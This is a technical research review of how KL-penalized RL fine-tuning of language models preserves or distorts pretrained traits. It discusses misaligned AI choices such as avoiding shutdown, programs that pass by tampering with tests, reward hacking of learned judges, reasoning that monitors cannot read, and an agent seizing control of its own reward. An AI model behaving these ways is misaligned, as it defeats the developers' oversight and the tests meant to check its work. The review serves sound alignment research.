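If the formula held across all prompts, a tuned model would be easy to describe. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor of text, and a prompt as a way to condition its prediction on some text having appeared. Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also works by conditioning, so the tuned model is still a predictive model and implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution. They worry that RLHF might instead produce an agent that acts to obtain reward, possibly by deceiving its trainers.

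One example is a reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise. Maximizing this reward is equivalent to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. If the hypothesis is right, everything else in the picture, such as the furniture, keeps the probability that the pretrained model gives it in pictures with cats.

Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They support it with Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, which would make the penalty an effective way to keep the model predictive if the theorem held in practice. They also point out that a reward may not determine which conditional the developer gets. A reward for helpfulness fits "This is a very helpful AI", but it also fits "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". The formula supports this point, because if both kinds of AI earn the same reward on the training prompts, the tilt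 preserves the relative weight they had after pretraining, and any difference between them shows up only on other prompts.

Researchers already knew in 2023 that tuned models often settle on one kind of good answer and stop producing equally good ones, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues note that this shouldn't happen in the limit that Korbak and colleagues describe, and that it may indicate other, more worrying departures from that limit. So the hypothesis, taken literally, is false for many training runs. A weaker version could still be true, in which most of what a tuned model does outside the rewarded behaviour comes from its pretraining. Researchers can test this by varying the pretraining and holding the later training fixed.

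### Exchanging tuning data between models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds per combination. They then scored each resulting model from −1 to 1 on 32 biases by comparing its answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts containing a biasing element.

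Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had tuned.

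Pretraining clearly mattered more than instruction data, but its effect was modest. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12 percent farther apart than models with the same pretraining, compared with 4 percent for instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here includes more than the training text. All the tuning was supervised, with no reward or KL penalty, so the study supports the weaker version of the hypothesis for instruction tuning but doesn't test the formula.

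### Changing the pretraining data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, avoided the problem of architecture by pretraining the same 6.9-billion-parameter network several times on about 550 billion tokens. One model read ordinary data. For another, the team filtered out most discussion of AI. Two more read ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well when the stakes are high. The team then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

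| Pretraining data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised training on 2.15 million conversations and direct preference optimization on 270,000 pairs. With instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the first kind of scenario, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

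This effect is much larger than the one for cognitive biases, but the later training did little to discourage the trait. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The training was therefore close to neutral on the trait, and the formula predicts that pretraining will persist in such cases. The team also trained each model only once and didn't try reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

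One result could not come from an exact tilt. After the later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. With two options and the same reward and β, an exact tilt multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may more easily learn what later training is meant to discourage. If so, pretraining affects how the model learns as well as where it starts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two other studies for a related asymmetry, in which later training has more trouble removing behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse.

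### Refusals lost while learning arithmetic

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested the closest real counterpart to the two-prompt model in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took two copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters and continued pretraining each for 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of what the model had already been trained on. One copy trained on ordinary web text, and the other on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Both then received the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. After this tuning, the two models scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following.

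Next, the team trained both copies with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The reward checked only the answer, and a KL penalty pulled the policy towards the instruction-tuned model. Both copies improved from almost no correct answers to about 59 percent. This training included no harmful requests, but the web copy's refusal rate on such requests fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety copy's by 6.1. With a second arithmetic task, the rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

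Refusals fell even though a penalty was active and the reward was unrelated to harmful requests. The formula does not apply to those prompts, but the result still counts against the conditioning hypothesis, because it is hard to see why an author's skill at arithmetic should be evidence that the author complies with harmful requests.

The difference between the copies is more puzzling, because the reference model affects the formula only through its probabilities, and these two looked almost the same. The safety copy may have refused by a wider margin, which the tests before GRPO could not detect. Lu and colleagues measured refusals with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token, so a model with a 60 percent probability of refusing looks the same as one with a 99 percent probability. A moderate push towards compliance would make the first model comply but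 not the second.

Lu and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism. In similar experiments with direct preference optimization, the weights of the two copies changed by almost the same amount, and a search for an internal "refusal direction" didn't cleanly separate them. Most of the protection disappeared when the safety text came before other web text in pretraining, and nearly all of it disappeared when the same 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion tokens of earlier pretraining. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harm.

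### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. Pretraining encourages this, since predicting text well requires accurate probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made it noticeably less so. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in an earlier model trained with RLHF and largely fixed it by adjusting the temperature, which means raising all the model's probabilities to the same power and rescaling them.

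The tilt predicts both the loss of calibration and its repair, once we account for shared weights. Suppose a network can't distinguish between the two-option questions in a group, so it must answer them all with the same probabilities, and its favoured option is right in 60 percent of them. A calibrated reference model gives that option a probability of 60 percent. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the favoured option earns 0.6 on average and the other earns 0.4. The tilt therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured option by exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1, its probability rises to 92 percent, although it is still right only 60 percent of the time.

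The table adds two groups of easier questions and the result of then applying a single temperature of 5.5 to all three:

| How often the favoured option is right | Its probability at the optimum | After the temperature adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 61% |
| 75% | 99.8% | 75% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 86% |

The repair works because the tilt exaggerates the model's confidence without changing which questions it is more confident about. It leaves the model slightly underconfident on the easiest questions, but it would be exact if the reward rose in proportion to the reference model's log-probability, as with the typicality bias described earlier.

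Calibration affects reward, because a policy that samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them gets less reward on average than one that always gives its most probable answer. Reward training therefore favours the second policy.

Newer algorithms also make models more confident. In Tomihari's experiments, GRPO made the next-token distribution more concentrated than it had been after supervised training. Tomihari attributes this to the similarity of features described above, since a rewarded sample usually consists of tokens to which the model already gave high probability, and the update raises their probability further. This could damage calibration even where the tilt would not. But a model that has become more accurate should also be more confident, and the experiments don't compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy.

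### Mixed languages

The best-known case of drift is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek rewarded the model only for accuracy and for following the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language.

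DeepSeek explains that the pretrained model had read text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. This accounts for the model's ability to mix languages, but not for how much it mixed them. Because the reward ignored language, the exact optimum could raise the overall share of mixed-language solutions to a problem only if they were correct more often than others. Even then, with a reward of 1 or 0, the share at the optimum can't exceed the reference share divided by the reference accuracy, whatever the value of β. If the reference model mixes languages in 2 percent of its attempts at a problem and solves it 40 percent of the time, the share at the optimum is at most 5 percent. If it solves the problem only 1 percent of the time, the formula gives 200 percent, so it sets no limit.

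Several studies suggest that language mixing isn't neutral. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked models through their development and identified reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main trigger for English–Chinese mixing. Forcing a model to reason in one language made it significantly less accurate on MATH-500 than letting it switch freely, and the researchers conclude that mixing is a deliberate strategy. The experiment shows that the trained model relies on switching, but the restriction also blocks words the model would otherwise choose, which could hurt any model that had acquired the habit. It doesn't show that mixed solutions were more often correct before the training, which would have to be true for the tilt to increase mixing.

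Other evidence is weaker. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing becomes more common on harder tasks and occurs mainly in the reasoning, while final answers tend to stay in the question's language. The limit above is also loosest on hard problems, so this finding fits the tilt, but it also fits other explanations. *x1* (2026), a study of a multilingual reasoning model, found small correlations between language mixing and net benefit. On a multilingual competition test, answers that mixed languages more than the starting model's had a net benefit of 0.85 percent, compared with 0.11 percent for those that mixed less. On an easier test, the figures were 0.26 and 0.21 percent.

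Language mixing can also appear without reinforcement learning. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning examples. In the four languages studied, at least 92.5 percent of its sentences were purely English, and most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question and then discussed it in English. The researchers traced this pattern to frequent quoting in the fine-tuning examples.

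The cause of R1-Zero's language mixing is still uncertain. The KL penalty in GRPO's standard form would not have stopped useful mixing from spreading, and at the small values of β in common use it does little to limit anything else. The best clue may be the effect of DeepSeek's remedy, an extra reward for language consistency, which reportedly made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. Under an exact KL penalty, rewarding one trait has no effect at the optimum on another trait that is independent of it in the reference model. If the runs were near their optimum, the lost performance suggests that language and correctness were not independent. If the runs were not near it, the extra reward may just have made training harder.

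### Unreadable reasoning

Some later models write reasoning that nobody can follow in any language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an extract from GPT-5's internal reasoning that the evaluation organization METR had uncovered. The extract includes the line "Ear illusions." among stray quotation marks, then seems to return to the coding task. Unreadable reasoning matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to check what it is trying to do.

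Sullivan and Koller measure language drift as the KL divergence of a model from human language, averaged over human text. They prove that this drift can grow without limit when training rewards only the final answer, but stays below a finite bound under supervised training on a fixed distribution. Because the reward depends only on the answer, the text before it can become anything without lowering the reward.

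Their model of reward training has no KL penalty. With an exact penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, no output's probability can fall by a factor of more than exp(1/β), so the drift can exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β nats. At β = 0.001 that limit is 1,000 nats, which hardly restricts the drift. But at the optimum, once the answer is fixed, the wording of the reasoning would contribute none of the added drift.

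Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they take this as a sign that developers can't keep reasoning readable without harming performance. The theorem is correct but doesn't support that conclusion well. If people get a problem wrong 20 percent of the time, a model's measured drift from human language grows without limit as its chance of a wrong answer approaches zero, even if it writes perfect English, because it stops making human mistakes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but reply that if a model gives a correct answer after reasoning that points to a wrong one, the meaning of its words has changed too. That could happen on problems people almost never solve, but when people sometimes succeed, a model could reproduce only their successful solutions, and its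 reasoning would be both correct and readable.

Their experiments give more direct evidence about the cause. Models drifted more under reward training than under supervised training when the task was new to them, so that training could not just draw out a skill they already had. We would expect the formula to be least useful here, because a model that rarely succeeds has few successful samples to learn from, and training also reinforces any odd wording in those samples.

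The strange text may help some models reason. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment by Jose (2025), who removed the illegible parts of some models' reasoning and found that performance dropped considerably. The trait was therefore not neutral in those models by the end of training. However, as with forced single-language reasoning, the models had to continue from text they would never have written themselves. For closed models such as GPT-5, outsiders also don't know whether a KL penalty was active.

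In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), people found R1's reasoning harder to follow than any of the alternatives, including summaries of the same reasoning and step-by-step solutions generated by a program. These ratings can't show how much reward training contributed to this difficulty, because people didn't rate reasoning from R1's starting model, which might have been just as hard to read.

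Sullivan and Koller also trained the same model several times on the same data, and each run developed its own peculiar language. If one unusual way of writing were clearly better for solving the problems, the runs should have moved towards it. They didn't, which suggests that chance decided much of the wording early in training and later updates reinforced it. A second model trained on the same tasks may therefore be unable to read the first one's reasoning.

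## What closeness to the reference model does not rule out

Developers often treat the KL penalty as a safety measure because it keeps the policy near a reference model they consider acceptable. Whether the policy also behaves acceptably depends on what the reference model already does, how much the policy can change within a given divergence, and where the reward is wrong.

### Harmful habits

Harmful habits can persist, just as harmless ones do, when the reward doesn't detect them. Suppose a coding assistant gets a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and 5 percent of the reference model's passing programs contain a security hole that the tests miss. At the optimum, 5 percent of passing programs still contain one, whatever the value of β. The share among all programs can rise if insecure programs pass more often than secure ones.

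A strong penalty also makes such a habit harder to remove. If developers add a check that takes 0.1 off the reward of an insecure program, the insecure share of passing programs falls from 5 percent to only 4.1 percent at β = 0.5, but to 0.4 percent at β = 0.04. A small β therefore helps when the reward is right, but it amplifies any mistake in the reward.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies such mistakes in a simple setting. The reference model produces bad outputs with a small total probability ε, and an automated judge scores them higher than good outputs by a margin γ. If γ is zero, the trained model produces bad outputs with the same probability. Otherwise the tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.5, bad outputs make up 13 percent of the trained model's outputs at β = 0.1 and 96 percent at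 β = 0.05. The judge would still look accurate in a test on the reference model's outputs, because it is wrong about only one in a thousand of them.

### What a KL budget permits

Suppose an event has probability p under the reference model and a policy raises it to a. The smallest divergence that allows this is

$$a \log \frac{a}{p} + (1-a) \log \frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

The policy reaches this minimum by keeping the reference model's proportions both inside and outside the event. Making the event certain costs −log p. For an event that the reference model produces once in a million outputs, the costs are:

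| New probability | KL (nats) | KL per token, for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 0.028 |

If a training log shows a divergence of 0.03 nats per token, the total over 500 tokens is 15 nats, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million output certain. Averaging over prompts can make the figure even smaller. A policy that matches the reference model on 999 prompts out of 1,000, and always produces the one-in-a-million output on the last, has an average divergence of 0.014 nats per response.

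In most training, developers choose β, and the divergence follows from that choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the normalizing constant Z is at least 1, so the factor exp(r/β)/Z is at most exp(1/β), and the optimum multiplies no event's probability by more than that. At β = 0.5 the limit is 7.4, which is a real safeguard, since an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model stays below one in 100,000. At β = 0.04, the default in TRL that Vojnovic and Yun mention, the limit is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and the bound no longer rules out anything a developer could hope to observe in testing. For a one-in-a-million event, the bound is useless at any β below 0.072, because it allows a probability of 1.

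The actual increase can be much smaller. If the rare event has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0.9, the event's probability rises only about twelvefold at β = 0.04. When every reward is either 0 or 1, the limit given earlier for mixed-language solutions applies to any event, so its probability can rise by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the reference model's success rate.

The dangerous prompts are therefore the ones on which the reference model hardly ever succeeds. Suppose it solves a very hard programming task honestly once in 100,000 attempts and passes the tests by tampering with them once in 10,000, and both get a reward of 1. At β = 0.04 the optimal policy passes practically every time, yet its divergence from the reference model is only 9.1 nats. Ten out of eleven of its passing programs pass by tampering with the tests, exactly the same share as in the reference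 model, as the theorem requires. But a developer who read a few hundred of the reference model's attempts would probably have seen no cheating, and now sees it in 91 percent of the optimal policy's attempts.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits these factors directly. It ranks the reference model's outputs by reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their reference probabilities. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer never multiplies an output's probability by more than 1/q.

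This leads to a guarantee about harms that the reward misses. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of output y. Then

$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, c(y)$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, states that sampling from the top 10 percent of actions causes at most ten times as much harm on average as sampling from the original distribution. This keeps hidden harms limited without anyone having to identify them, as long as they are rare or small in the reference model.

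A KL budget gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer with the same divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most log 100, about 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats can raise it to 38 percent. KL divergence averages the log-ratio over all outputs, so a policy can use the whole budget to make a single output more likely.

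The guarantee has conditions. Carey shows that a quantilizer has the best worst-case performance if the part of performance that the reward omits has an upper limit, so that the reward cannot greatly underestimate performance. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and does badly in repeated games. The factor applies to each decision separately, so a harmful plan that needs ten unusual actions in a row could become 10¹⁰ times as likely at q = 0.1. Quantilizing the whole plan at once would avoid this compounding.

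Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a reward that differed from the intended goal. The quantilizers did better than a reinforcement learner in all three, because the learner exploited the flawed reward each time. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a hill-climbing car and a pinball game. The guarantee applied only to the pinball task. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

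Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, is similarly limited because it makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model. This limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't prevent it. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as N grew, the method increasingly chose actions whose predicted scores were too high.

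### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

So far the reward has had a maximum. Learned reward models often have none, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can then fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward used in training as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

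Whether a small divergence from the reference model limits the average reward depends on how quickly large rewards become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average under the reference model, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on divergence, some policy satisfies both.

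Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, where c is a constant. These outputs contribute at least c to the average reward, since each is worth more than t. As t grows, the policy uses them less and less often, and the divergence shrinks to zero. For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 10:

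| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Policy's probability | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

If the true value is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence from the reference model vanishes cannot improve it. The policy in the last row is therefore no more useful than the reference model, and all of its extra reward is error. The tilted distribution doesn't avoid this problem, because Z is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed, so the objective has no optimal policy.

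If the errors are light-tailed instead, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward, and any gain in reward goes to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as β approaches zero. The earlier result on independent features gives a short proof, since the KL optimum tilts V and X separately. The proof requires Z to be finite at every β, which rules out tails that are exactly exponential. If V and X are both Gaussian with equal variances, half of any gain in average reward is a gain in true value.

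Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard Gaussian and the reward is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error has mean zero and variance 4. Nearly all outputs with very high rewards then have V between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. As the reward increases, their average true value approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because outputs with V closer to 1 need less error to reach the same reward. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall during long optimization, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

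They tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling-7B and one based on Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia-based model's scores for random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for text written by Llama-7B-chat. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that produced the best one 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026, because the sequence was so improbable under Llama. The same divergence would allow picking the best of several hundred thousand ordinary outputs. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out more extreme scores elsewhere.

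A model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and their distribution has no truly heavy tail. The theorem matters when that maximum is very large. Kwa and colleagues stress that their low-divergence policies are one family among many, and that ordinary penalized training may well find more useful ones. They expect problems to be more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hit a target. The policy can then gain reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its other outputs decline.

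Bounding the reward, the obvious remedy, removes the infinite rewards but does not prevent the cheating in the programming example. Every verifiable reward is already bounded. A bounded reward can also fail to reflect the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that if developers clip a stock-trading agent's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the *Rényi divergence* of order α > 1:

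$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, it gives more weight to the outputs whose probability has risen most. In the limit, it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps at log(1/q). At order 2, the three policies in the table have divergences of 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7 nats, and the policy closest to the reference model by KL divergence is the farthest away. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included attacks with reward-inflating tokens, higher-order penalties also kept the training reward closer to the true reward than the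 KL penalty did.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, also find that large probability ratios matter when rewards are between 0 and 1. They bound the reward model's average error on the policy's outputs by its root-mean-square error on its training data times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. If the reward model was trained on the reference model's outputs, this factor is 316 for the first policy in the table, which raises an event's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1 percent with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. The bound is very loose here. No error can exceed 1, so errors on 1 percent of the outputs add at most 0.01 to the average. Without a limit on the reward, the same change in probability could do far more harm.

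### When the reference model is only an imitation

The sections above treat the reference model as trustworthy, but any trust developers have in it comes from its imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that closeness to an imitator doesn't imply closeness to the people it imitates.

Training an imitator keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ people). Suppose the imitator matches people except that, once in a thousand times, it takes an action people never take, and the policy is identical to the imitator. Then KL(people ‖ imitator) is about 0.001 nats and KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

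A good imitator will leave this kind of gap in unfamiliar situations, because it has no data on what people would do there. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts human behaviour well, and an event that has never happened so far.
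2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. This needs some extra code, say Δ bits, to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions.
3. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't favour either. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. When the event happens, the policy can follow the second program. Its divergence from the imitator is at most Δ log 2 nats over its whole lifetime.

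If Δ is 1,000 bits, the total is 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per token over a million tokens. The bound holds even if the people in the data would never have behaved this way. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They think near-maximal reward may itself be dangerous, because an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward. They still prefer KL to total variation distance, because under the latter only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

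The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference model and the environment. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the reward was how positive each reply sounded to a sentiment model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy was designed to keep its total KL divergence within 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, so the policy could collect many such scores in one conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With the 10-nat limit, the policy only partly succeeded with this strategy. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred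 the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89 percent of the time.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain an event that has a one-in-22,000 chance under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so they conclude that the policy was farther from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible but hard to check. Mixtral learned from text in general, which may contain many blank templates and broken transcripts, so silence may be more common there than in classrooms. The experiment also doesn't test the most worrying part of the theory, because the teacher's silence was a simple behavior and not a clever plan to maximize reward. It does support the practical advice to count total divergence and not divergence per token, because a larger fraction of the teacher's turns was empty when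 they lengthened the conversations and kept the 20-nat budget.

Real networks may spread probability less widely than Solomonoff induction does. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when neural networks were fitted to robotics demonstrations, their predictive variance shrank to near zero away from the data. The KL penalty then kept the policy close to poor predictions and made training unstable. Those networks predicted continuous movements, and a language model's uncertainty may behave differently. Still, a reference model can fail in unfamiliar situations by assigning too little probability to good actions as well as too much to bad ones.

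Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrations. If three such explanations give an action probabilities of 20, 10 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities then sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do, so a policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrators. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic.

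### Correcting the reward

Other proposals leave the reference model unchanged and look for errors in the reward. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, human experts label some outputs, and developers use the labels to correct the judge that supplies the reward before training on it. Ordinary samples from the reference model rarely include the bad outputs. If there are many kinds of bad output and each label corrects only one, labeling these samples takes roughly 1/ε times as many labels as their alternative, *envelope sampling*. The envelope gives each output the highest probability it could have after training on any reward close to the judge's, then rescales these values so they sum to 1. Experts therefore see the outputs that training might make common. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it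 with samples from the reference model did not. The method assumes that the judge's reward is within a certain distance of the true reward, which developers usually can't verify.

Developers can also lower the reward for responses where its estimate is unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling and presents it as an alternative to keeping the selected outputs near the reference model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that a sufficiently pessimistic reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary. It reports that policies trained with the pessimistic reward avoided reward hacking without the penalty, whereas policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with it. Pessimism may protect the quality that the reward measures, but it does nothing to preserve traits the reward doesn't measure, including harmless ones that developers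 wanted to keep.
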